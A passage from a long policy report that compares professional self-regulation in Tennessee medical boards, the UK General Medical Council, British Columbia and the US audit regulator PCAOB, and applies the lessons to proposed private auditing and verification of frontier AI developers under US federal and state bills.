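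The alarm board also pursued Adam Jackson, a former soldier whose start-up made software that recognised the faces of known offenders on security cameras. Jackson said the demand for a licence effectively shut his business down because getting one would have taken months, Allensworth recalls in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise*. An administrative court later ruled that he did not need one, according to the Beacon Center's *Edge AI v. Tennessee Alarm Systems Contractors Board* (2018). The board had stretched its law to cover a new technology, as the dentists had done with teeth whitening.

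Under the Tennessee Code's *Board for licensing alarm systems contractors* (2019), only one of the board's five members had to come from outside the contracting business. The State of Tennessee's *Alarm Systems Contractors* shows that contractors still need a licence, although Allensworth has described the state as getting rid of it. Since July 2021 a state commissioner has run the programme, which is a bigger change than adding review because it takes the decisions away from practitioners. Comparing decisions from before and after 2021 would be a good test of whether the contractors' control had caused the imbalance, but Allensworth had finished her research by then.

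### Busy boards and whom they protect

In the hypothetical example, the board acts on 55 of 200 complaints, or 27.5%, compared with almost 5% for complaints against doctors in the national data for 2003. Only 5 of the 55 actions respond to a customer. A captured board can take many actions, so the total does not show whether it is protecting the public or its members' incomes. Public Citizen's ranking avoids this problem by counting only actions against licensed doctors, but a regulator that reports a single total for all its enforcement does not.

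Anyone judging a board's record needs to know who complained and what harm they alleged, as well as whom the board acted against. Somebody who pulls teeth without any training is dangerous, and a licence would mean little if a board ignored people who worked without one. North Carolina's letters, however, look protective of dentists because the complaints were about prices, the evidence suggested that the service was safe, and most board members sold it themselves.

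Professional loyalty can make the same people strict with outsiders and forgiving towards colleagues. Allensworth describes one meeting of Tennessee's medical board in Legal Talk Network's *The Licensing Racket Takes Aim at Professional Licensing in America* (2025). When members discussed rules for entering the profession, they talked about patient safety but not the shortage of doctors. Later that day, they cited the shortage as a reason to restore the licence of an obstetrician who had traded drugs for sex with eleven patients.

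Active supervision lets a reviewer veto a board's threat against a competitor, but the reviewer has nothing to veto when the board closes a complaint against a colleague. Ohio's law excludes discipline of individual licensees from review. A Minnesota bill listed in the North Carolina Medical Board's *North Carolina Dental Board Case* (2017) would have created an office to approve or reject boards' enforcement actions. That office would not have helped a patient whose complaint led to no action, unless it could also reopen the case.

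## The United Kingdom's General Medical Council after Shipman

After the teeth-whitening case, several American states let someone outside a licensing board stop it from treating competitors too harshly. In the United Kingdom, an outside authority can go to court when the General Medical Council (GMC), which registers and disciplines the country's doctors, treats a doctor too leniently. Doctors have also lost their majority on the GMC. Before these changes, the GMC worked much like an American board.

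### When doctors elected the council

The GMC dates from 1858. By the late 1990s it had 104 members, and doctors elected just over half of them. The council decided who could practise, wrote the rules, and had its own members sit on the committees that judged doctors accused of breaking them. A reorganisation in 2003 cut the council to 35 members but left elected doctors with 19 seats, still a majority.

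Critics had complained since the 1980s that the GMC disciplined doctors too rarely, too mildly and too inconsistently. Scandals over incompetent surgeons and sexually abusive doctors strengthened their case. The worst involved Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester. A jury convicted him in January 2000 of murdering 15 patients, and a public inquiry later concluded that he had killed at least 215. The GMC removed him from the register only after his conviction.

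The GMC had dealt with Shipman once before, in 1976, when he admitted forging prescriptions to get pethidine, an opioid to which he was addicted. It sent him a warning letter and let him keep practising. Like the Tennessee panel that restored Lapaglia's licence, it saw him as a doctor recovering from addiction. Striking him off would have kept him out of general practice for at least a time, and he committed nearly all his murders after 1976. But the killings went on for two decades because hardly anyone suspected them, and even a council full of outsiders would have had no complaints about them to act on.

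Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the Shipman Inquiry, reported on the GMC in December 2004. She concluded that wherever its procedures left room for discretion, the GMC had put fairness to doctors ahead of protecting patients. She noted that many doctors thought the council was there to represent them. She recommended explicit standards for every stage of a case and a separate body to judge cases that reached a hearing.

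### The reforms

Some of the changes predate Smith's report, and the rest took more than a decade.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Parliament creates the authority that can appeal lenient decisions |
| 2004 | Case examiners start deciding which cases go to a hearing |
| 2008 | The standard of proof falls from the criminal standard to the balance of probabilities |
| 2009 | Elections end, and lay people and doctors get equal numbers of seats |
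| 2012 | A separate tribunal service takes over hearings |
| 2016 | The GMC gains its own right to appeal tribunal decisions |

The Privy Council, a formal body of advisers who are mostly senior politicians, now appoints the GMC's members. Candidates apply in open competition, and the Privy Council judges them against published criteria.

Lay people also gained a role much earlier in each case. When an investigation ends, two case examiners, only one of whom may be a doctor, must agree on what happens next. They can close the case, issue a warning, agree "undertakings" that limit what the doctor does, or refer the case for a hearing. American boards leave this decision, which ends most complaints, largely to doctors, so this reform may affect more cases than the change in who sits on the council.

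The Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service (MPTS) runs the hearings. It draws three-person tribunals from a pool of about 300 people, and a typical tribunal has a lawyer as chair, one other lay member and one doctor. Members get several days of training before they start and another day each year, and the service pays them. A doctor whose case reaches this stage cannot negotiate a settlement. The GMC funds the MPTS, which is legally one of its committees, but the service operates separately and GMC members do not judge cases.

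Unlike Tennessee's board, tribunals must follow published sanctions guidance, which lists the factors that make misconduct more or less serious and gives a usual sanction for some offences. The usual sanction for possessing child pornography is erasure, the removal of a doctor from the register. The guidance steers tribunals away from warnings and conditions for sexual misconduct and towards suspension or erasure. A court can overturn a decision that ignores the guidance.

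The outside authority is now called the Professional Standards Authority for Health and Social Care (PSA). It reviews every tribunal decision and can ask the High Court to replace any decision that it thinks fails to protect the public. So the members of a British tribunal, unlike those of an American board, know that an outside body may challenge their decision for being too lenient.

### The McAllister case in three stages

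Allensworth and Gallagher compare Lapaglia's case with that of Dr Katie McAllister. In May 2015 she gave a friend an opioid painkiller and a sedative from her own prescriptions, to calm the friend's nerves before a tattoo. The friend died that night of a suspected overdose. Police searched McAllister's home and found similar drugs, along with vials of midazolam, a sedative used in surgery. She said she had brought the vials home from work by accident.

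The tribunal service immediately imposed an interim order that stopped the doctor from practising. A criminal court acquitted her of culpable homicide in June 2017 but convicted her of supplying one drug and possessing another. That November a tribunal accepted her explanation for the vials and believed that she understood how serious her mistake was. It still suspended her and required her to prove that she was fit to return.

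The GMC then learned that McAllister had left the drugs out with a message telling her friend to take them together and help herself to the rest of the wine. McAllister had also handed over more painkillers at the tattoo parlour. The vials came in different concentrations and from different batches, which suggested that she had taken them from work more than once. A new tribunal met in September 2020 and worked through three stages.

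1. *What happened?* The GMC's lawyer had to prove the new allegations on the balance of probabilities. The tribunal considered whether taking the vials had been dishonest, and found most of the allegations proved.
2. *Is the doctor fit to practise now?* At this point the tribunal could consider her past, including the 2017 case, her convictions and a drink-driving offence in 2019. It decided that she had neither accepted responsibility nor shown insight, and that her fitness to practise was "impaired", the legal term for a doctor who is unsafe or has seriously breached the profession's standards.
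3. *What sanction will protect the public?* The sanctions guidance lists factors that point towards erasure, and says that even one may be enough. The tribunal found five in McAllister's case and erased her from the register in October 2020.

Separate stages let a tribunal hear about a doctor's past before it chooses a sanction, which Lapaglia's panel never did. Allensworth and Gallagher think the first two British stages overlap and would combine them for American boards.

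The case is less useful as evidence about how a tribunal's membership affects its decisions. McAllister came before six panels. Three had one doctor and two lay members, one of whom was a lawyer. The other three had two doctors and a lawyer. Allensworth and Gallagher do not say which panel made which decision, so doctors may have had the majority when she was suspended, when she was erased from the register, or both times.

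Training and pay also did not stop the 2017 tribunal from believing a story that turned out to be false. The GMC had to investigate further to correct the mistake. The erasure came more than five years after the friend's death, which is slow even by the standards of American boards, but the interim order had kept McAllister away from patients during the criminal case.

### Comparing Britain with Tennessee

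Allensworth and Gallagher compared their five years of Tennessee orders with two years of MPTS decisions, from 2019 and 2020, to see whether the two cases were typical. As before, severe sanctions are those that stopped a doctor from practising.

| Type of case | Severe sanctions, UK | Severe sanctions, Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| All cases (218 in the UK, 264 in Tennessee) | 88% | 56% |
| Sexual misconduct | 95% | 67% |
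| Fraud | 89% | 63% |
| Personal misuse of drugs or alcohol | 57% | 100% |

The overall gap is far too large to be due to chance. The fraud result is also solid, with 150 cases across the two places. The evidence on sexual misconduct is weaker, with only 50 cases, though chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 4% of the time. The drug and alcohol figures cover only 15 doctors and could easily be due to chance.

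Some of Allensworth and Gallagher's choices make Tennessee look stricter than it is. They treated the state's revocations, surrenders and retirements as equal to a British erasure, which is effectively permanent and follows a public hearing.

A bigger difficulty is that the two counts include different kinds of cases. All 218 British cases went to a tribunal, and case examiners had already resolved many milder cases through warnings and undertakings. Tennessee's 264 cases include consent orders, so they cover doctors who agreed to probation, whereas the British figures leave out doctors who agreed to similar limits. Allensworth and Gallagher estimate that case examiners resolve less than a third of the complaints the GMC takes seriously. If the true share is close to a third, including those cases would add about 109 doctors to the British total, nearly all with modest outcomes. The British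 share of severe sanctions would then fall from 88% to about 59%, almost the same as Tennessee's.

That adjustment may go too far. American boards also handle complaints out of public view, and Allensworth and Gallagher think they may send private letters in as many as 90% of the cases they take seriously. Some of the doctors who got those letters would have received a public warning in Britain. Including those doctors would lower Tennessee's figure as well, perhaps by much more. The British filtering should distort the sexual misconduct figures least, since the guidance discourages mild outcomes in such cases, so those figures are probably the best evidence that Britain is stricter with doctors it finds guilty.

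The kinds of misconduct differ too. Improper prescribing accounted for 79 of the Tennessee cases and almost none of the British ones, and Tennessee's board let two-thirds of those doctors keep practising. Without these cases, the board's share of severe sanctions rises from 56% to about 65%, so prescribing explains a little over a quarter of the gap with Britain.

The comparison also reverses when measured by the share of all doctors who face a severe sanction. Allensworth and Gallagher report that in 2018 Tennessee took serious public action against about 0.02% of its doctors, compared with 0.008% in the UK. Both percentages look too low, because the case counts they report imply annual rates of roughly 0.12% in Tennessee and 0.03% in the UK, which had about 300,000 registered doctors. On either set of figures, Tennessee stops a larger share of its doctors from practising.

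Allensworth and Gallagher reply that Tennessee probably has more misconduct. Doctors in the National Health Service have little to gain from selling prescriptions or performing unnecessary operations, and Britain has had no opioid crisis on the American scale. This is plausible, but nobody has measured misconduct in either place. Britain could be stricter than Tennessee with the doctors who reach a tribunal and still miss more of the doctors who should face one.

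### How much credit membership deserves

Even if British discipline is stricter, Allensworth and Gallagher's data cannot show that having fewer doctors in charge is the reason. By 2019 every reform was in place. Tribunals had lawyers, training, guidance and a lower standard of proof than in the past, and two bodies could appeal lenient decisions. Tennessee's board had only the lower standard of proof. Any of the other reforms might explain the difference, or they might work only in combination.

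Guidance and appeals may matter more than who sits on a tribunal. A tribunal with two doctors must apply the same guidance as a tribunal with one, and the PSA reviews both. Doctors on a tribunal who wanted to protect a colleague would have to explain in writing why the guidance did not apply, knowing that a court might read their reasons. But doctors might never have accepted strict guidance if they had still controlled the council that published it.

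Comparing British tribunals with one another would be a better test, because they all follow the same rules but only some have a majority of doctors. If tribunals with one doctor gave harsher sanctions for similar misconduct, membership would be the likely reason, as long as the service did not assign particular kinds of cases to particular tribunals. Allensworth and Gallagher had the tribunals' published decisions but did not report this comparison.

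### Whether harsher discipline is safer

Allensworth and Gallagher acknowledge that a harsher result does not by itself prove that the British system works better. Many British doctors would say that harsh discipline can make patients less safe. Their main example is the case of Dr Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician in Leicester.

In February 2011 a six-year-old boy, Jack Adcock, died of sepsis in the care of Dr Hadiza Bawa-Garba. She had missed signs of how ill he was, but she was also covering for absent colleagues, and a computer failure had delayed his test results. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015. In 2017 a tribunal took the hospital's failings into account and suspended her for a year. The GMC thought this too lenient and appealed, and in January 2018 the High Court ordered that she be struck off the medical register. Seven months later the Court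 of Appeal restored the suspension, and she eventually returned to work.

Thousands of doctors saw themselves in her position. Many feared that prosecutors or the GMC would use their written reflections on mistakes against them, and became reluctant to write honestly. If doctors hide errors, hospitals can't learn from them, and other patients may suffer the same harm. The government asked Sir Norman Williams, a surgeon, to review the law on gross negligence manslaughter. In 2018 he recommended that the GMC lose its power to demand such reflections and its right to appeal. Medical Protection's *Reforming the GMC* notes that a separate review by Dr Leslie Hamilton reached the same view on appeals.

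This is a good argument against severely punishing honest mistakes made in a badly run hospital. It is much weaker when a doctor has sold prescriptions or assaulted patients, because nobody hopes to learn from that doctor's candid reflections. The case also shows that the right to appeal a lenient decision can lead to an overly harsh sanction, though a higher court corrected this one.

Investigations themselves can do harm. An internal GMC review in 2014 found that 114 doctors had died while under investigation between 2005 and 2013, 28 of them by suicide or suspected suicide. Some of these doctors were already ill or addicted, which may have been why the GMC was investigating them, so the figure does not show how many deaths the process caused. The deaths are still a strong reason to make investigations quick and humane, which need not mean lighter sanctions.

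Another worry is that harsh discipline falls unequally. The GMC had found that employers referred ethnic minority doctors to it at about twice the rate of white doctors. Fitness to Practise News' *GMC reports progress in reducing BAME disproportionate referrals* (2026) describes a 57% reduction in the disproportionate referral of ethnic minority doctors and doctors who qualified abroad. The same outlet's *GMC research finds case characteristics, not protected characteristics, most closely linked* (2026) reports that a GMC study of ten years of cases linked outcomes most closely to criminal convictions, the type and severity of the allegation, and who had referred the doctor. The study found no reliable independent link with characteristics such as ethnicity.

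That finding is reassuring about how the GMC treats similar cases once it receives them, but it doesn't rule out unfairness in who gets referred. If employers are quicker to report minority doctors, and cases from employers end in harsher sanctions, then a study that adjusts for the source of the referral will understate the inequality. The minority doctor will still have faced an investigation that a white colleague might have avoided.

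In September 2026 the PSA called for improvements in how regulators investigate and decide allegations of sexual misconduct, according to Fitness to Practise News' *PSA report highlights need for stronger handling of sexual misconduct cases* (2026). The 95% rate of severe sanctions covers only doctors whom a tribunal has found at fault, so weak investigations could still be keeping other cases from reaching a tribunal.

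### The 2026 draft Order

The British government now wants to replace most of the law that governs the GMC, and some of its plans would undo parts of the earlier reforms. It published a draft General Medical Council Order in March 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026) explains the draft.

The largest change to discipline would let case examiners impose any sanction, including removal from the register, if the doctor accepts both the sanction and the finding behind it. They would decide on written evidence, without a hearing. The doctor would have at least 28 days to respond, and the examiner could impose the sanction if the doctor did not reply. The GMC could also use a single examiner instead of two, so the law would no longer guarantee that a lay person took part.

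These "accepted outcomes" would resemble the American consent orders that Allensworth and Gallagher want to abolish. They should be quicker than a tribunal and less distressing for witnesses and doctors. As safeguards, the GMC would have to publish the sanctions, and a doctor who refused one would face a panel that was not bound by any promise of leniency. But the PSA could only ask the GMC to revise an examiner's decision, whereas it can take a panel's decision to court. If most cases ended with examiners, far fewer would be open to court challenge, which is the strongest check on leniency. The PSA supports a less adversarial process but has called for clearer safeguards on the power to revise examiners' decisions.

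The draft also drops the equal split between doctors and lay people. A board of up to 14 members would run the GMC, with no seats reserved for doctors, although the Department of Health and Social Care thinks it extremely likely that some members would come from the regulated professions. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, objects to the reforms and asks in *Reform the GMC to protect patients and doctors* (2026) for a system that puts doctors "at the heart of decision-making".

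The tribunal service would continue, renamed the Medical Tribunal Service, and doctors and other regulated professionals could fill no more than half the seats on the committee that runs it. The GMC would set the rules for who sits on each panel.

Other provisions would leave regulators less discretion. The GMC would have to remove any doctor convicted of a listed sexual offence, whatever the sentence, and the doctor could not reapply unless a court quashed the conviction. The draft would abolish the rule that generally stops the GMC from investigating allegations more than five years old. The GMC would also have to give the PSA the information the PSA needs, and the PSA could get a court order if the GMC refused. As Williams recommended, the draft would stop the GMC from demanding doctors' reflections in disciplinary cases.

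His other recommendation, to abolish the GMC's right to appeal tribunal decisions, has caused the most trouble. An earlier government had agreed to it, but the draft keeps the right and extends it to interim orders. The change followed Lord Mann's review of antisemitism and other racism in the health service. He was concerned about how tribunals had handled several prominent cases. In its response, the GMC (2026) described both measures as government proposals that came from his review.

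The Department of Health and Social Care argues that the GMC has used its power to appeal sparingly and successfully, in the cases of over 60 doctors since January 2016, or about six a year. Doctors' groups reply that the PSA can already appeal. The Doctors' Association UK (DAUK, 2026) says that if the GMC kept the power, it would act as "investigator, prosecutor and appellant". Since the PSA reviews every tribunal decision, a second body with the same power may add little. The GMC's successful appeals are a good reason to keep its power only if the PSA would have let some of those decisions stand, which the department's consultation document does not address.

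The dispute has delayed the Order. Lord Mann's review came out on 4 June 2026, less than three weeks before the consultation was due to close. The BMA began legal action, and DAUK's solicitors argued that the government had presented his recommendations misleadingly. The government extended the deadline to 21 July and then agreed to consult again. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026) opened on 3 December with a revised draft and includes specific questions about oversight of disciplinary decisions. The PSA (2026) welcomed the reconsultation. It closes on 11 February 2027, so Parliament will not settle before then who can appeal a lenient decision.

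### British Columbia's new law

The British reforms have influenced Canada. In 2018 the government of British Columbia asked Harry Cayton, a former head of the PSA, to examine the province's dental regulator. His criticisms went well beyond dentistry and led to the Health Professions and Occupations Act, which passed in 2022 and took effect in April 2026.

Under the old law, members of each health profession elected most of the board of their regulator, which Canadians call a college. Now the government appoints every board member after a merit-based selection process, and half must come from outside the professions. The colleges still investigate complaints, but separate panels hear disciplinary cases. A new superintendent oversees the colleges.

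A newspaper column, *Oversight of doctor conduct falls short in Manitoba* (Lett, 2026), suggests that British Columbia may offer a solution to Manitoba's problems. But British Columbia's law was less than four months old when the column appeared in July. At eight months it is still too new to judge, because many of the cases that finish in its first year will have begun under the old system.

Better evidence should come once the new panels have decided a few hundred cases, because researchers could compare them with the same colleges' earlier decisions. This comparison would avoid the differences in medicine and law that complicate any comparison between Britain and Tennessee. But it would not isolate the effect of membership, because British Columbia changed its boards, hearings and oversight at the same time.

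## The US audit regulator created after Enron, and plans for private AI auditors

In 2002 the US Congress ended self-regulation for accountants who audit public companies. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to regulate them and fixed the number of accountants who could sit on it. The PCAOB supervises firms as well as individuals, which makes it a closer match for AI oversight than a medical board.

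An auditor checks a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Investors rely on the opinion, but the company pays for it.

### When accounting firms reviewed one another

From 1977, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main association, ran a peer review programme for firms that audited public companies. Every three years, another firm examined a sample of the reviewed firm's audits and its quality control system. The firm under review usually chose and paid its reviewer. The largest firms reviewed each other, and none ever failed a review.

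In 2001 Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. That November, Enron admitted that it had overstated four years of profits by nearly $600 million, and it went bankrupt in December. A month later, Andersen announced that it had passed its review. A review that samples a firm's audits can easily miss a bad one, but the large firms also had little reason to be harsh, since a firm they criticised might review them next. Andersen had a strong reason to keep Enron happy, because in 2000 it earned $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from other work for it.

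A Public Oversight Board, made up mostly of people from outside the accounting firms, monitored the programme's reviews. But the profession paid for the board, and it could not punish anyone, so its outside members could do little. In 2000 the board planned special reviews to find out whether firms held investments in the companies they audited, and the AICPA's members refused to fund them. The board voted to dissolve itself in January 2002.

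### How Congress built the new board

In June 2002 WorldCom, a telecoms company that Andersen also audited, disclosed that it had wrongly accounted for $3.8 billion in expenses. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next month.

The Act gives the PCAOB five full-time members. Exactly two must be, or have been, certified public accountants, so the board has some accounting expertise but accountants cannot outvote the other members. An accountant can be chair only after at least five years out of practice. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, appoints the members, approves the board's rules and budget, and can increase or reduce its penalties.

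Most of the board's money comes from a levy on public companies, based on their market value. Audit firms therefore cannot withhold its funding, as they did with its predecessor, and legislators do not keep most of the money, as Georgia's legislators do with the fees doctors pay.

The board inspects firms without waiting for a complaint. Its inspectors visit firms with more than 100 public company clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. They choose which audits to examine, read the auditors' working papers and question the people who did the work. The board can fine firms and individuals, bar people from working for audit firms, and revoke the registration a firm needs to audit public companies.

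Congress kept some of the old secrecy. The board cannot publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Disciplinary cases also normally stay private until they end, so investors can keep relying on an auditor without knowing the board has brought charges.

Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but Congress limited the relationship. A committee of independent directors must hire the auditor, so managers no longer pick the people who check their figures. Congress also barred audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand it over to someone else after five years.

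### Inspection results and penalties

The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. By the board's count, this share rose from 34% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. The four largest US firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) did better, at 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024.

Inspectors mostly pick risky audits and look at the hardest parts of them, so the 39% figure doesn't apply to American audits as a whole. A company's accounts may also be right even when its auditor did too little to check them. Still, one in five is a lot for the best-resourced firms, more than twenty years after the reform.

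The board punishes few of the problems its inspectors find. In 2019 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 808 seriously deficient audits that inspectors had found at the four largest firms since the board began. In that time the board had brought 18 cases against those firms or their staff, about one for every 45 deficient audits, and fined them $6.5 million in total. Many deficiencies do not deserve punishment, so the ratio does not prove that the board was too lenient. Still, the rate is low for a board on which accountants have never had a majority.

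Penalties then rose sharply under Erica Williams, who became chair in January 2022, and reached a record $35.7 million in 2024. The rules about who could sit on the board had not changed, so the increase probably came from the members themselves and what they wanted to do, as Wasserman said of Wisconsin's medical board. About 70% of the 2024 total came from one case, in which KPMG's Dutch firm paid $25 million over widespread cheating on internal training exams. The total is therefore weak evidence of how the board treats poor audits.

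There is better evidence that inspections work. Some countries let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audit companies listed in the United States, while others long refused. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The prospect of inspection seems to make auditors more willing to give clients bad news, even though the clients pay them.

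### How KPMG got the inspection plans

KPMG did badly in the PCAOB's inspections in the early 2010s. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB inspections official, who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board would inspect that year. Another former PCAOB employee at KPMG later obtained plans for the 2016 and 2017 inspections from a former colleague still at the board who was looking for a job at KPMG. Senior people at the firm used the information to recheck audits and improve the paperwork before inspectors saw it.

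KPMG reported the leak in 2017 and dismissed the people involved. In 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in a settlement that also covered cheating by its American staff on training exams.

The limit on accountants' seats did not prevent any of this, because the leaks came from staff. Inspectors have to understand auditing, most learned it at an audit firm, and the firms can offer them better-paid jobs. Making inspectors wait before joining a firm they had inspected would have removed much of the temptation. The same problem could arise in AI oversight, where the people best able to test a model often have job prospects at the company that made it.

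### The board since 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian ruled in June that the provision did not belong in that kind of bill, and the board survived.

Williams left in July 2025, and the SEC, under its new chair, Paul Atkins, invited candidates for all five seats. In January 2026 it appointed four new members, including a retired EY partner as chair. It also cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9%, to $362 million, and members' pay by more than 40%. The board had already postponed a new standard on firms' quality controls by a year. The standard would require the largest firms to appoint at least one outsider to review those controls.

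Accountants still hold only two of the five seats. But without changing that rule, a government can lighten enforcement by replacing the members and cutting the budget. Defenders of the changes could say that elected officials should be able to redirect a regulator they think costs too much. It is too soon to know whether audits will get worse.

### What carries over from individuals to firms

Medical boards rely mostly on complaints, while the PCAOB inspects audit firms for problems. Inspections would suit AI, because a member of the public is unlikely to know that a developer skipped a safety test. Inspectors need access to records, though, and those records have to exist. Auditors, for example, must keep their working papers for seven years. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that AI oversight starts too late without records made at the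 time and independent verification.

Personal sympathy probably matters less when the accused is a firm with thousands of staff, because PCAOB members don't have to face it in person as Loyd faced Lapaglia. But the most severe sanction, revoking a firm's registration, is harder to use. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a criminal conviction, which the Supreme Court overturned three years later. Tens of thousands of people lost their jobs, including many who had never worked on Enron, and companies had only four large firms left to choose from. Revoking the registration of one of those four would leave its clients with three. A regulator that can't realistically close a firm needs lesser sanctions, such as fines, limits on new work and bans on the individuals responsible.

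Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a government might be just as reluctant to shut down one of those companies. It could more easily restrict a single model or one use of it, much as a medical board can stop a doctor from prescribing opioids while letting him keep practising.

The PCAOB regulates auditors, and the SEC is responsible for the companies they audit. A similar system for AI would need someone to audit the developers, someone to oversee those auditors, and someone to act on what they find.

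### Regulatory markets and private governance

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed regulatory markets, in which the government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would write the detailed rules and check that its customers followed them. The regulators would compete for business by finding cheaper or better methods, and the government could revoke the licence of one that failed.

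Dean Ball, a policy writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes a voluntary system called private governance. A developer that met a licensed private body's standards would be protected from some lawsuits. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says he likens this system to bank supervision, and that the non-profit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Supporters call the private bodies independent verification organisations.

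The case for both proposals is that developers understand their models better than legislators do, and that rules written into law soon go out of date. Private verifiers could hire people whom a government agency can't afford and change their tests when the technology changes. But verifiers would compete for developers' business, and if two charge the same, a developer has an obvious reason to choose the one that is easier to satisfy. Both proposals therefore depend on the government noticing when a verifier is too lenient and revoking its licence.

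Poor work by a verifier might also stay hidden for years. A company's false accounts often come to light when it runs out of money, but a model with weak safeguards against helping people make biological weapons may cause no harm until someone uses it to make one. So a government that judged verifiers only by results could keep licensing a bad one until there was a disaster.

### California's SB 813 and other state plans

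California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have let private organisations accredited by the state attorney general set safety standards. Developers who met those standards would have been protected from lawsuits over harm. The bill failed in the 2026 session.

The shield was meant to persuade developers to join, and it would also have made them certain of what the law required. But it might have made it harder for people harmed by a certified model to win compensation, and developers would have had less to fear from risks that the private standard missed. Connecticut enacted a weaker version in spring 2026. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers in a multi-year pilot, and certification helps a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

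A briefing published by the Minnesota House of Representatives describes licensed verifiers as "fully independent from industry". A licence could bar verifiers from owning shares in a developer or being run by a developer's former executives, but it is harder to see how they could be fully independent of the companies that choose and pay them.

### The federal drafts

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a verifier licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce.

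The verifier would have checked whether the developer followed its own published safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. It could have asked for unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the government could have sought fines of up to $1 million a day from a developer that refused access. The verifier would have reported to CAISI twice a year. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* adds that CAISI could revoke a verifier's licence for losing its independence or using obsolete methods.

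The draft defined a model as adequately safe if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Weighing the two is partly a value judgement. An engineer can estimate how much a model would help someone build a weapon, but has no special authority to decide how many faster medical discoveries would justify that danger. A verifier's staff, hired by the developer, would make that judgement for the public.

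According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The verification requirement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which separates two jobs that the draft had combined. A large developer, one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has more than $50 million in revenue, must hire an auditor each year to check that it follows its own framework. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

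Only developers with at least $10 billion in such spending and more than $5 billion in revenue must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that this approach spares smaller companies unnecessary red tape.

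The verifier must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for a softer version before officials see it. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. A verifier can keep its licence if it warned about a problem and recommended an adequate fix but the developer ignored the advice, which gives verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing.

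The bill does less to punish a verifier that stays silent. It fines developers, while a verifier that does poor work faces corrective action or the loss of its licence. If only two or three organisations can do the work, officials may hesitate to revoke a licence, as they would with a large audit firm. The bill also makes a licensed verifier immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a small verifier might refuse to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But this immunity would usually prevent people harmed by a careless verifier from suing it, whereas investors can sue a careless auditor.

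Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by December 2026. By then Trahan had revised it again, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the new version would not override stronger state laws.

### The audits Illinois will require

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Under its law, SB 315, annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law and assess the internal controls meant to keep it compliant.

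The developer hires the auditor under conditions described in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor must have shown that it is competent, including by employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. As in the FRONTIER Act, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the results. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

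An audit of this kind can show that a developer broke its own promises, but a developer with a weak safety framework could pass by following it. The law also requires auditors to use generally accepted auditing standards. Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but frontier AI has no agreed equivalent.

The developer would choose and pay the auditor under every one of these plans.

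| Plan | Is it compulsory? | Who chooses and pays? | Who licenses the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's regulatory markets | Yes | Developer | Government |
| Ball's private governance | No | Developer | Government |
| California's SB 813 | No | Developer | State attorney general |
| June 2026 federal draft | Yes | Developer | CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Yes | Developer | No licence |
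| FRONTIER Act, safety assessment | Yes | Developer | Department of Commerce |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Developer | No licence |

### The objection to hiring your own referee

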